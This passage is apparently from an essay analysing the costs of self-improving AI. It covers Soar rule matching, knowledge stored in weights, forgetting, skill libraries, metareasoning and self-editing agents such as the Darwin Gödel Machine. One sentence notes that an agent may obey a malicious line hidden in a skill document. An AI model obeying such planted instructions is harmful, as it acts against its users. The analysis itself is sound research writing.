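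Kennedy and De Jong point out that even with faster matching, additional rules can slow a program by giving it more options to consider. They ran Soar on long series of problems and found that it never used about half of its chunks. In a simulated tank battle, deleting chunks that had gone unused for 5,000 decision cycles significantly reduced the total solving time.

They also found that Soar sometimes stopped learning because its existing chunks were general enough to cover the remaining problems. There are 5,329 possible problems of turning one arrangement of four blocks into another, but Soar stopped creating chunks after at most 76 problems in each of five runs. A flat learning curve in Soar could therefore mean that it had mastered a small domain.

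By the mid-1990s, researchers had workable remedies both for rules that were slow to match and for large numbers of fast ones. Nobody had shown that the remedies would work together in every domain, but match cost no longer looked like a fundamental barrier to symbolic learning.

### What a network pays to hold a fact

Most neural networks do not test stored facts one at a time. A dense network uses all its weights for every token. Each weight requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion operations per token, plus some work to relate the token to earlier text. Training the model on a new fact changes the values of its weights but not their number, so the next token takes as long as before, whether or not the model ever uses the fact.

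A simple memory shows how this is possible. Suppose each fact consists of a question, represented by a vector $k_i$, and an answer, represented by a vector $v_i$, all of length 1. The memory stores every fact in one matrix:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by the question $k_j$ gives

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i.$$

The first term is the correct answer, and the rest is interference from other facts whose questions point in similar directions. The multiplication takes the same time however many facts the matrix holds, but the interference grows. For $N$ facts with random vectors in $d$ dimensions, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{(N-1)/d}$ times the size of the answer. With 1,000 dimensions, this ratio is 0.1 for 11 facts, about 0.3 for 101, and 1 for 1,001.

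A trained network does much better than this because it can arrange its vectors to reduce overlap and filter out small errors. But its facts still share the same weights, so storing too many makes the network less accurate, instead of slowing it down the way too many rules slow a rule system.

In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much a language model can hold by training models on made-up biographies. Their models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a 7-billion-weight model would hold 14 billion bits, which they estimated was more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues reported about 3.6 bits per weight, but they tested how well models memorized random strings, not how well they answered questions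 about facts, so the two results don't conflict.

Morris and colleagues also found that models memorized individual examples until they ran out of capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns. Filling a network can therefore be useful, since a rule that covers many cases takes less space than the cases. But this doesn't help with arbitrary facts such as telephone numbers, which have no pattern.

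A model needs more weights to store more of these facts. At 2 bits and two operations per weight, each additional bit adds one operation per token. A 50-bit fact needs 25 weights and so adds 50 operations to every token, whether or not the token is related to the fact. At full capacity, a dense network therefore does an amount of computation proportional to all the knowledge it stores, just as a rule system with an ordinary matcher does.

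The network's extra computation is still much easier to manage, because fifty operations are a tiny and predictable addition to 14 billion. No single fact can make the network 25 times slower, as a few chunks did in the magic-square task. Storing knowledge in weights therefore eliminates chunks that are slow to match, but some of the extra computation remains because a large store of knowledge requires a larger model.

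### Using only part of a large network

Mixture-of-experts layers weaken the link between how much a network stores and how much it computes. They replace one large block of weights with many smaller blocks, called experts. A small component called a router scores each expert for the current token, and only the highest-scoring experts run. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge as a model of the same total size with 32 experts, which used just 8.8% of its weights on each token. The model with experts therefore stored almost nine times as much knowledge per operation as the dense model.

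The router reintroduces a form of matching because it selects which stored knowledge to apply. In DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, each of 58 layers has 256 experts, from which the router selects 8, plus one expert that always runs. The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token. Scoring an expert takes 7,168 multiplications, one per router weight, so all the routers together account for about 106 million of those 37 billion weights, or 0.3%.

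This matching takes little compute because each expert holds a great deal of knowledge. The number of experts also stays the same when the model learns another fact, whereas Soar added a new rule each time. But the whole model has to stay in memory even though most of it is idle. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 671 gigabytes. Much of the burden has therefore moved from computing time to memory.

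### Forgetting when the weights change

Soar's chunking never changed or deleted an existing rule. A network has to store new knowledge in weights that already hold old knowledge, which can damage the old knowledge.

Suppose a network has only two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, and outputs $w \cdot k$ for an input $k$. It has learned to output 1 for the input $(1, 0)$, using the weights $(1, 0)$. It now has to learn to output 0 for the input $(0.6, 0.8)$, for which it currently outputs 0.6. The usual correction moves the weights along the new input, to $(0.64, -0.48)$. This corrects the output for the new input but lowers the output for the old one from 1 to 0.64.

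The weights $(1, -0.75)$ give the right output for both inputs, so this loss is not due to a lack of capacity. Training that alternated between the two inputs would approach those weights. Pretraining benefits from this by mixing material on many subjects, whereas a self-improving system often learns one thing and then the next.

Rehearsing old material reduces forgetting, but the amount to rehearse grows as the system learns more. If it repeated every earlier lesson along with each new one, 100 lessons would require 5,050 rounds of practice. Practical systems rehearse only a sample and lose some of what they learned.

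In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how large the loss can be. They taught a language model new facts, then tested it on other questions it could answer before the training. Its score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

Their own method reduced the fall to 11% while teaching the new facts equally well. Their model includes a large table of memory slots, only a few of which contribute to any one token. Training changed only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. This restores some of the separation between items that a rule store has, but it also means the model has to look items up again. It does this efficiently by splitting each slot's address into two halves. With 1,000 possible values for each half, it can find the best of a million slots after comparing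 about 2,000 half-addresses.

### Models that edit themselves

SEAL, presented by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT in 2025, is an attempt to have a language model decide how to update its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of its implications. It then trains on those notes and answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers, which makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

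SEAL tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, hardly better than no training. Adding the model's own notes raised this to 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after it. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. The model had thus learned to write effective training material for itself, though people had supplied the passages and the questions that determined the reward.

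These scores come from separate updates, each starting from the same model. When the team applied updates one after another, accuracy on earlier passages declined as the number of updates grew. This is not surprising, because the reward had never included remembering earlier passages. The model could still learn from 200 passages when it trained on the notes for all of them together, which again suggests that training in sequence causes much of the forgetting.

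These updates are also slow. SEAL has to train and test a copy of the model to score a single set of notes, which took 30 to 45 seconds, whereas Soar could add a chunk as soon as it had solved a subgoal.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers appears to cause less forgetting than training on answers from another source. Idan Shenfeld, Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared the two in 2025 and found that, when both reached the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning damaged old abilities less. The amount of forgetting depended closely on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from its original ones. Training on a model's own samples tends to keep that distance small. Staying close to the original model may also help explain why ordinary reinforcement learning adds so few solutions that the base model could not find.

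In 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues extended this idea to learning from examples. A model with a worked example in its prompt serves as the teacher for a copy whose prompt lacks the example. In their tests, one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only a few skills, and an autonomous loop might make thousands of updates.

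### How the costs grow

The two designs put the main costs in different places. The table compares what happens as the amount of stored knowledge increases.

| Design | Cost of each step | Cost of adding knowledge | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with an ordinary matcher | Grows in proportion to the number of rules | Low | A single rule can be extremely slow to match |
| Rules with Doorenbos's matcher | Nearly constant in most systems tested | Low | Expensive rules remain possible |
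| Dense network with spare capacity | Constant | High, because it requires training | New learning can damage old knowledge |
| Dense network at full capacity | Grows in proportion to stored knowledge | High, and may require a larger model | Facts interfere with one another |
| Mixture of experts | Depends mainly on how many experts run | High | Large memory needs, and forgetting remains |

Storing knowledge in weights therefore moves most of the problem from using knowledge to adding it. This suits a model that learns once and then answers millions of questions, because the computation used for training is spread over all of them. It is less suitable for an agent that learns from every task and may need each lesson only once or twice.

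Minton's formula still applies if training time replaces matching time. Suppose an update like SEAL's takes 40 seconds and saves 2 seconds each time the agent uses what it learned. The agent has to use it more than 20 times to save time overall, and more often still if the update makes it worse at other tasks. An update can also be harder to reverse than a bad rule. Kennedy and De Jong could delete one chunk and leave the rest of Soar unchanged, but nobody can reliably remove one fact from a network without affecting others, so a loop usually has to return to saved weights and lose everything it has learned since. If an agent will use a lesson only a few times, storing it as text or code can take less time than updating the weights, though the agent then has to search for the right lesson.

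## Skill libraries: the cost of finding and trusting stored procedures

Saving a skill to a library takes an agent only seconds, but the agent later has to find the right one and decide whether to rely on it. Chen and colleagues point out that changes to a model's skills accumulate indefinitely, unlike its revised answers, which disappear when a task ends. The library the agent has to search therefore keeps growing unless something removes old entries.

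### From Voyager's programs to skill documents

Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, set the pattern for later skill libraries. It turned the description of each stored program into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, it added the five programs with the closest embeddings to the prompt for GPT-4, which wrote the agent's code.

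Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. Its progress levelled off late in a run without the library, and it found 73% fewer items without the step that judged whether a task was complete. But a run lasted only 160 rounds, so the library stayed small. Its programs were also easy to tell apart, such as one for making a pickaxe and one for fighting a zombie.

The skills that agents such as Claude Code and Codex use in 2026 are mostly written instructions. A skill is a folder containing a document with the skill's name, a short description and a procedure, and sometimes scripts or reference files. The harness first shows the model only the names and descriptions, and the model opens the full document if the skill seems relevant.

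### Who writes the skill

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such documents help. It ran seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks from fields such as healthcare, finance and software, and checked the results with fixed tests. The agents passed 24.3% of the tasks without skills and 40.6% with human-curated skills, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. In a further test, five of the combinations wrote the relevant procedures themselves before starting, and on average they scored 1.3 points lower than with no skills.

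In a later version of the study, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found almost the same gain from curated skills, 16.6 points. Self-written skills did worse than before, and the three combinations that used them scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below their results without skills. The new procedure probably explains some of the decline. The agent wrote the skills in one session and had to use them in a fresh one. In 10 of 12 audited attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, it never looked at them in the second session, so those attempts don't measure how good the skills were.

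Neither version tested Voyager's method. The agents wrote their skills before solving the task, and in the later version they were told not to solve it. A self-improvement loop would normally write a skill after a success, when it has a record of what worked. The results are good evidence that models can't reliably write procedures they don't already know, but they don't show whether models can write useful skills from experience.

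Several newer methods revise skills after trying them. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an agent retrieved skills, attempted the task, judged its attempt and then rewrote the skills for that task. When the collection included curated skills, this method raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on SkillsBench from 40.1% to 48.2%. The model's pass rate was 51.2% when it was given the curated skills directly, so the method closed almost three-quarters of the gap.

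The method produced that gain mainly by helping the agent use knowledge that somebody had already written down. The extra attempt let the agent practise on the task it was about to do, but practice alone seems to have done little. When the team removed the curated skills from the collection, the same procedure left the pass rate almost unchanged, at 37.9% instead of 38.4%.

It is hard to say which method works best. SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills, which also improve skills automatically, report results on SkillsBench too, but *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores because the benchmark has changed. Its 87 tasks include 79 of the 86 that SkillRevise used, and some of those 79 have new instructions. CoEvoSkills reports 85 tasks.

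### Whether agents reuse what they store

Storing a skill is worthwhile only if the agent uses it again. Two systems from 2024 seemed to benefit from reusing skills in mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes proofs for the proof checker Isabelle and keeps a library of lemmas. TroVE solves word problems in Python and keeps a library of functions. It makes 15 attempts at each problem: five without the library, five that create a new function, and five that use a function already in the library.

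In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that the two systems hardly ever reused what they had stored. Further tests suggested that the systems did better mainly because they corrected their own attempts and compared several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) looked more closely at LEGO-Prover. The system used relevant lemmas in its proofs, but there was no sign that the same lemma helped with several problems, even after small edits. Its advantage over simply prompting the model disappeared once both had the same computing budget.

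These are strong results about the two systems, but competition problems are a difficult test of reuse because people write them to be different from one another. Even an ideal library might contain few lemmas that apply twice. An agent that prepares the same kind of financial report every week has much more to gain from reusing stored procedures.

Success on a task is also weak evidence that a skill is reusable. In the clearest win for self-written skills that Li and colleagues audited, an agent had to stop parts of a web page from jumping around as it loaded. The skill named the components at fault, listed the page elements that the tests would check and gave an order for the fixes. It worked perfectly, but its instructions were specific to that page.

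### Finding one skill among thousands

Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills in the spring of 2026, though some appeared in more than one source. To test how well an agent can search a large collection, Liu and colleagues gathered 34,198 skills and added the curated ones from SkillsBench. When they used the task description as a single query, the top five results contained 47% of the curated skills for that task. When Claude could search repeatedly and inspect the results, this rose to 65.5%.

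They then made the conditions gradually more realistic, with these results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Skills available | Tasks passed | Gain over no skills |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 20.0 points |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2% | 15.8 points |
| Curated skills mixed with similar ones | 43.5% | 8.1 points |
| Search of the whole collection | 40.1% | 4.7 points |
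| Search of the collection without curated skills | 38.4% | 3.0 points |
| None | 35.4% | – |

The largest single loss came before the agent had to search. In the third row, it generally had five skills to choose from, but the extra ones looked relevant because they came from a search for that task. Claude loaded every curated skill in 31% of runs, down from 49%. In the hardest condition, two weaker models scored slightly lower than they had without skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead such models, but a difference of one or two points over 84 tasks could easily be chance.

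Li and colleagues, by contrast, report that discovery is usually not the bottleneck. Their agents chose only among the skills supplied for the task, so they had few chances to choose the wrong one. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that much of the difficulty comes from having to choose among similar skills.

A more controlled experiment supports this. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Xiaoxiao Li (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to pick the right skill from lists of 5 to 200. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. Both models were always right with 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30% when half of the 20 were lookalikes, such as "compute average" beside "calculate sum".

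A simpler explanation for the decline with longer lists than the phase transition Xiaoxiao Li describes, which she likens to a capacity limit in human memory, is how the lists were built. The 200 skills came from 40 categories with five versions each, so short lists contained few similar skills and the full list contained all five versions of each. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five versions would score 20%. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a much smaller drop for the same study, with accuracy still at 64% for 256 skills, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

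The number of skills a library can hold before selection gets worse also depends on the model. *SkillCoach* (2026) adds real but irrelevant skills to a library until selection quality falls by at least 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stays down. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached that point at 26 or 27 irrelevant skills, and another model reached it at about 194.

### Reading and following a skill

Once the agent opens a skill, the document takes up space in its context, the text the model processes at each step. Models often use information less reliably when the context is long. In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested whether models could find a fact when the question shared few words with it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Newer models may do better, but an agent working for hours accumulates far more than 32,000 tokens.

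Long skills help less than short ones. On SkillsBench, tasks with skill documents of standard length gained 21.5 points, whereas the five tasks with the longest documents gained 0.7. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, compared with 10.1 for those with four or more. These comparisons involve different tasks, and people may write more for harder ones, so they don't prove that length itself reduces the gains.

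*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured finding a skill separately from following it. It used 177 tasks built around 79 real skills and scored only requirements that a strong model would not meet without the skill. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill 97% of the time but followed only about 61% of the procedure. DeepSeek V4 Pro opened the right skill 32% of the time, but when it did, it followed the procedure almost as well as GPT-5.5. Switching DeepSeek from Claude Code to Codex doubled the rate at which it opened the right skill, to 65%.

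Following a skill faithfully helps only if the skill is right. PRODIGY could prove that its rules held, but a skill document has no such guarantee. Li and colleagues audited a case in which an agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. Its self-written skill listed the measurements as millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both later attempts ran the script without question and gave a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well, so the official answer was also open to dispute.

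Even good skills can do harm. In the first version of SkillsBench, agents did worse on 16 of 84 tasks when given curated skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that the worst drop was 39.3 points and links such losses to tasks the model already handled well, where the skill gave conflicting advice. Skills from strangers add a security risk, because an agent that treats a document as instructions may obey a malicious line hidden in it.

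### How much a skill has to save

Minton's utility formula for PRODIGY's rules can be rewritten in tokens. For one skill, the average benefit per task is

$$U = f\,h\,S - D - (f h + w)\,L - w\,W.$$

Here $f$ is the share of tasks to which the skill applies, $h$ is the chance that the agent loads it when it applies, and $S$ is the number of tokens it saves. The agent searches on every task, and $D$ is the skill's share of the tokens used in searching. The agent loads the skill by mistake on a share $w$ of all tasks. Reading the skill takes $L$ tokens, and following it by mistake wastes another $W$.

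Suppose a library has 100 skills, each of which applies to 1% of tasks and saves 30,000 tokens when it applies. Following the wrong skill wastes 10,000 tokens. Each skill has a 50-token description and a full document of 1,200 tokens, about the median that Li and colleagues found. During a task, the agent calls its model 21 times, and each call processes the whole context. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, a token present from the start costs as much as $1 + 20 \times 0.1 = 3$ new ones. A description then costs as much as 150 new tokens, and a full document as much as 3,600.

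The first column of numbers below assumes that the agent sees every description on every task. The other two assume that it searches an index instead, which uses 3,000 tokens per task, or 30 for each skill. The last column also assumes that many skills resemble one another.

| | All descriptions in context | Index, distinct skills | Index, similar skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the skill when it applies ($h$) | 60% | 50% | 20% |
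| Loads it by mistake ($w$) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Tokens saved | 180 | 150 | 60 |
| Cost of searching | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of reading | 29 | 25 | 25 |
| Cost of wrong selection | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Net benefit per task | −19 | +75 | −45 |

In the first case, most of the overhead comes from showing the skill's description on the 99% of tasks that don't need it. An index removes most of that overhead, which makes the skill worthwhile even though the agent misses it more often. When skills are similar, the agent opens as many documents as before, but most are the wrong ones.

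The token count leaves out the main reason for having skills, which is to solve tasks the agent would otherwise fail. If a skill also raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and a solved task is worth 200,000 tokens to the user, the skill adds 40,000 tokens to $S$. The first column's loss of 19 tokens then becomes a gain of 221. An agent doing valuable work can therefore benefit from even a very inefficient library, as long as the skills are good.

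### Pruning, indexing and training

Deleting skills that the agent never opens takes little effort, and it worked for Soar's unused chunks. It is riskier with a language-model agent, which may ignore a good skill because its description is vague, whereas Soar's matcher found every rule that applied. A count of uses can't distinguish that skill from a useless one. Merging near-duplicates and rewriting their descriptions would address the errors that Xiaoxiao Li found more directly.

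Testing each skill would be more reliable but can take more runs than the skill justifies. If a skill raises the pass rate from 50% to 70%, about 90 runs with it and 90 without would usually be enough to detect the difference. If it raises the rate only to 55%, about 1,560 of each are needed. Running the same tasks with and without the skill reduces these numbers, but a loop that adds skills every day could still test only a small fraction of them.

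The best evidence is for better indexes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on an internal test rose from 49% to 74% when it could search for tools instead of having them all listed in its context. Opus 4.5, a stronger model, gained less, rising from 79.5% to 88.1%. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* describes a system that also records which skills depend on others. That system maintained its performance with 200 to 2,000 skills while using fewer tokens. According to the survey, nobody has compared such methods under the same conditions.

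In a hierarchical index, the agent chooses a category first and then a skill within it. Three choices among ten options each can cover 1,000 skills, but a wrong early choice rules out the right skill. If each choice is correct 95% of the time, the agent reaches the right skill in about 86% of cases. A skill for charts in financial reports might belong under finance, graphics or writing, so a single hierarchy will work badly for some searches.

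If a skill is trained into the weights, the agent no longer has to search for a document or read it. Shenfeld's method has a model with an example in its prompt teach a copy without one, and a skill document could take the example's place. If the training costs as much as 10 million tokens, and the skill saves 30,000 tokens on 1% of tasks, the agent must do about 33,000 tasks before the training breaks even. The model may also forget other things. The training would have to be repeated for the next model, whereas a document can be reused. Training therefore makes most sense for skills that an agent needs constantly.

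Even with these remedies, the agent must still work out which stored procedure applies, and that work is match cost in the original sense. Soar's matcher was exact but could be extremely slow. Searching thousands of skill descriptions takes little computing time, and a skill's length limits how much computation is needed to read it. The problem is instead that the agent misses skills or chooses the wrong ones.

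The strongest models lose little by having to find skills themselves when the set is small and the skills are distinct. In a large public collection, the loss is severe. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about three-quarters of the benefit of the curated skills when it had to find them itself. It still did slightly better than with no skills, so an overgrown library seems more likely to give a strong model little benefit than to make it perform worse.

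## Metalevel overhead: the cost of reasoning about one's own reasoning

Before an agent searches its skill library, deciding whether the search is worthwhile takes additional computing time, and so would deciding how much time to spend on that decision. Lenat complained about a practical version of this problem in Eurisko, where judging a new heuristic could take more effort than using it.

### When to stop deliberating

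Suppose a courier expects to earn £50 on route A and £48 on route B. Checking the traffic has a 20% chance of showing that B is worth £60, and otherwise shows that it is worth £45. Without checking, the courier takes A and expects £50. After checking, the courier takes B one time in five and averages $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 50 = £52$. The check adds £2 on average, so the courier should make it only if it uses up less than £2 of working time.

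Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this reasoning into a rule for computer programs in 1991. Let $U(a)$ be a program's current estimate of the value of action $a$, and $U_c(a)$ its estimate after a computation $c$. In simplified form, the net value of the computation is

$$V(c) = E\big[\max_a U_c(a)\big] - \max_a U(a) - \text{cost}(c),$$

and the program should carry it out only if this is positive. A computation that can't change the decision has no benefit, however much it reveals. If the traffic report could raise the estimate for B only to £49, the courier would take A regardless.

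But applying the rule also takes time. If estimating the odds takes £2 worth of the courier's time, that cancels the whole benefit of the check. The courier could first estimate whether estimating the odds is worthwhile, but that would take time too, as would deciding whether to do it, and so on without end.

Russell and Wefald ended the regress of reasoning about reasoning by using a simple, fixed procedure at the top level. Their programs judged each computation as if they would have to act immediately afterwards, and estimated its benefit from statistics gathered in advance. This method takes little computation but is shortsighted. Suppose a program favors option A, and option B would be better only if two separate reports are both good. Neither report alone would change the decision, so the program reads neither. Their program for the board game Othello still competed well with a standard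 search while examining far fewer positions.

### Eurisko's control of its own work

Eurisko worked in three nested loops, which chose a topic, then a task within it, then a heuristic to run. It stored these loops as concepts that it could edit, and it recorded the average time and memory each function used. A heuristic that requested information could also limit how long Eurisko spent finding it.

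Eurisko used its timing records to identify mistakes in its heuristics. Each heuristic had a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a slower test of whether it was. If the slow test takes 100 milliseconds, a quick test that takes 10 and rules out 90% of cases reduces the average time to 20 milliseconds. A quick test that takes 120 milliseconds only adds to the delay. Lenat reports that this fault occurred many times in heuristics that other heuristics had written, and that the records allowed Eurisko to find and correct it. They also helped Eurisko detect when it was probably stuck in an endless loop.

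Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its control loops always ended in bugs, which Lenat attributed to its inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. Changing a loop safely is harder than monitoring it, because it requires predicting how the new code will behave on every later task rather than just comparing a few numbers. Mistakes in a control loop are also harder to recover from. A bad heuristic wastes some time, but a broken control loop can prevent a program from running the heuristics that would have found the fault.

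### What a Gödel machine has to prove

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rules out such mistakes by demanding a proof. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. Part of the machine acts in the world while another part searches for proofs about possible changes to any of its code, including the proof searcher. It makes a change only after proving that

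$$E[U \mid \text{switch now}] > E[U \mid \text{keep searching}].$$

The right-hand side includes the value of any better change that further searching might find. A proof therefore shows both that the change is good and that the machine should stop searching. No higher level is needed to decide when to stop, which in theory fully resolves the regress.

In practice, the search for a proof is hopeless for nearly any interesting change. If each step of a proof offers 10 possibilities, there are $10^{50}$ candidate proofs of 50 steps. The machine also needs axioms that imply the effects of a change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on how the underlying model was trained, and nobody has axioms that settle which. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there may also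 be beneficial changes whose benefit the machine can never prove.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine was hard to achieve until powerful language-model agents arrived. But systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine became feasible by dropping the proof requirement, so they lack the guarantee that made the original design attractive.

### Models that learn how long to think

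A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It has no separate controller. The same weights that produce the next step also determine whether the model checks its work, starts again or stops, so choosing to continue takes no more computation than writing another token. This removes the explicit metalevel from each decision, but the model still has to learn during training to choose well.

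Early reasoning models often reasoned for longer than they needed to. Xingyu Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that such models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional ones to add 2 and 3. On mathematics problems, the models' first solution was correct in more than 92% of cases, but they often went on to write several more. The researchers called this overthinking. They cut one model's output on the MATH500 problems by 48.6%, without reducing its accuracy, by training it on shorter versions of its own correct answers.

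Overthinking is unsurprising if the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose another 1,000 tokens of checking raise the chance of a correct answer from 92% to 93%. Training will then favour the extra checking, because it adds 0.01 to the average reward and costs nothing. The usual remedy is to charge for length, for instance with the reward

$$r - \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer, $n$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is a price. If 1,000 tokens cost 0.02, the same check lowers the average reward by 0.01. Training then applies something like Russell and Wefald's rule in advance, so the model doesn't have to calculate the value of each step. But people have to set the price, and the right price for a medical question may be far too generous for a spelling correction.

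AdaptThink, a 2025 method by Jiajie Zhang and colleagues, trains a model to choose between reasoning at length and answering directly, and gives it a small bonus for answering directly. On three sets of mathematics problems, it shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 53% on average and raised accuracy by 2.4%. The model learned to save long reasoning for harder problems.

Models that learn when to stop still leave some useful information unused. In another 2025 study, Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether an intermediate answer was correct. Stopping when the classifier was confident saved 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Yue Wang and colleagues found that models also make the opposite mistake on hard problems, often abandoning a promising approach too early. A general penalty on length could therefore reduce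 unnecessary reasoning but make this early abandonment worse.

These studies used fairly small or early reasoning models, and newer ones may be better at judging when to stop. The regress no longer occurs at each step because models learn when to think during training, and the computation this takes can be spread over millions of later answers.

### Agents that edit their own harness

In each iteration, the Darwin Gödel Machine picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. A language model reads the parent's logs from a task and proposes one general improvement. The parent then receives this proposal as a programming job and edits its own code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then another 50 if it can still edit code, and the most promising agents attempt 200.

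After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks used to test it, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The improvements included replacing a piece of text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

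Two comparisons suggest that the design of the loop mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, progress tapered off quickly, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. Keeping only the latest agent also worked less well than keeping an archive, because one bad edit made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

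The Darwin Gödel Machine could therefore improve by editing its own working code many times, which Eurisko could not do. Its language model could program competently, and the system discarded any agent that could no longer edit code. However, the agents cannot alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents, which correspond to the part of its own program that Eurisko had tried most ambitiously to change.

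Most of the expense comes from testing. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a full run of either its own method or the Darwin Gödel Machine, using newer models, would cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, mainly for evaluation. Eurisko's overhead also came mainly from testing. Whether a run is worth its cost depends on how often people use the resulting agent. If a solved task is worth $10, raising the success rate from 20% to 50% adds $3 per task, and a $22,000 run pays for itself after about 7,300 tasks. If the evolved agent also costs $1 more per task to run, the run pays for itself after 11,000 tasks.

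That extra computation can also make a new design look better than it is, since an agent that tries each task three times will usually beat one that tries it once. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) proposes a control that spends extra computation on each test task by letting the agent revise its harness for that task alone and try again. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that in many settings, a large share of the gain from editing harnesses came from overfitting to the benchmark or from extra computation during the test.

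Overfitting can't explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress. The harness evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used to evolve it, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. But extra computation would also help on new models and benchmarks, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from better design. Later papers report higher scores, including 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), but their systems use different language models, which makes the methods hard to compare.

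### A 1% saving in training time

AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to write programs, has helped speed up Gemini's own training. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications on the chips that train Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Faster training can in turn help produce AlphaEvolve's successor.

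The 23% speedup shortened training by only 1% because the operation was a small part of the work. Running 23% faster means taking about 19% less time, so the operation must have taken up only about 5% of training time, and even an instantaneous version would save no more than that.

A 1% saving also compounds very slowly. Suppose a first round of training and improvement takes 100 days, and each round makes the next one shorter by a fixed percentage:

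| Saving per round | Time for ten rounds | Savings needed to halve the length of a round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 days | – |
| 1% | 956 days | 69 |
| 10% | 651 days | 7 |
| 30% | 324 days | 2 |

At 1% per round, halving the length of a round would take nearly 14 years, and AlphaEvolve would have to find a new 1% saving in every round. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each turn of the feedback loop took months.

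The search may still have been an excellent investment. Saving 1% on a $100 million training run would save $1 million, and AlphaEvolve needed only days for work that had taken engineers months. The loop gains little speed mainly because most of its time goes to work that this improvement doesn't affect, not because the search is expensive.

### Changing the improvement procedure itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine turns a failed task into a proposed improvement by following instructions that people wrote and its agents can't change. In a 2025 position paper, Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar argued that self-improving agents generally share this weakness. They want agents to assess their own abilities, plan what to learn and evaluate how well their learning worked, and they call this intrinsic metacognition. They argue that current agents mostly rely on people to design these processes,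 and that a fixed design may stop working as the agent or its tasks change.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in *Hyperagents*. They combined an agent that solves tasks and an agent that makes improvements into one program. The second agent can edit the whole program, including its own code, so it doesn't need a third agent to improve it, which would itself be fixed. The second agent started with only one instruction, to modify any part of the code.

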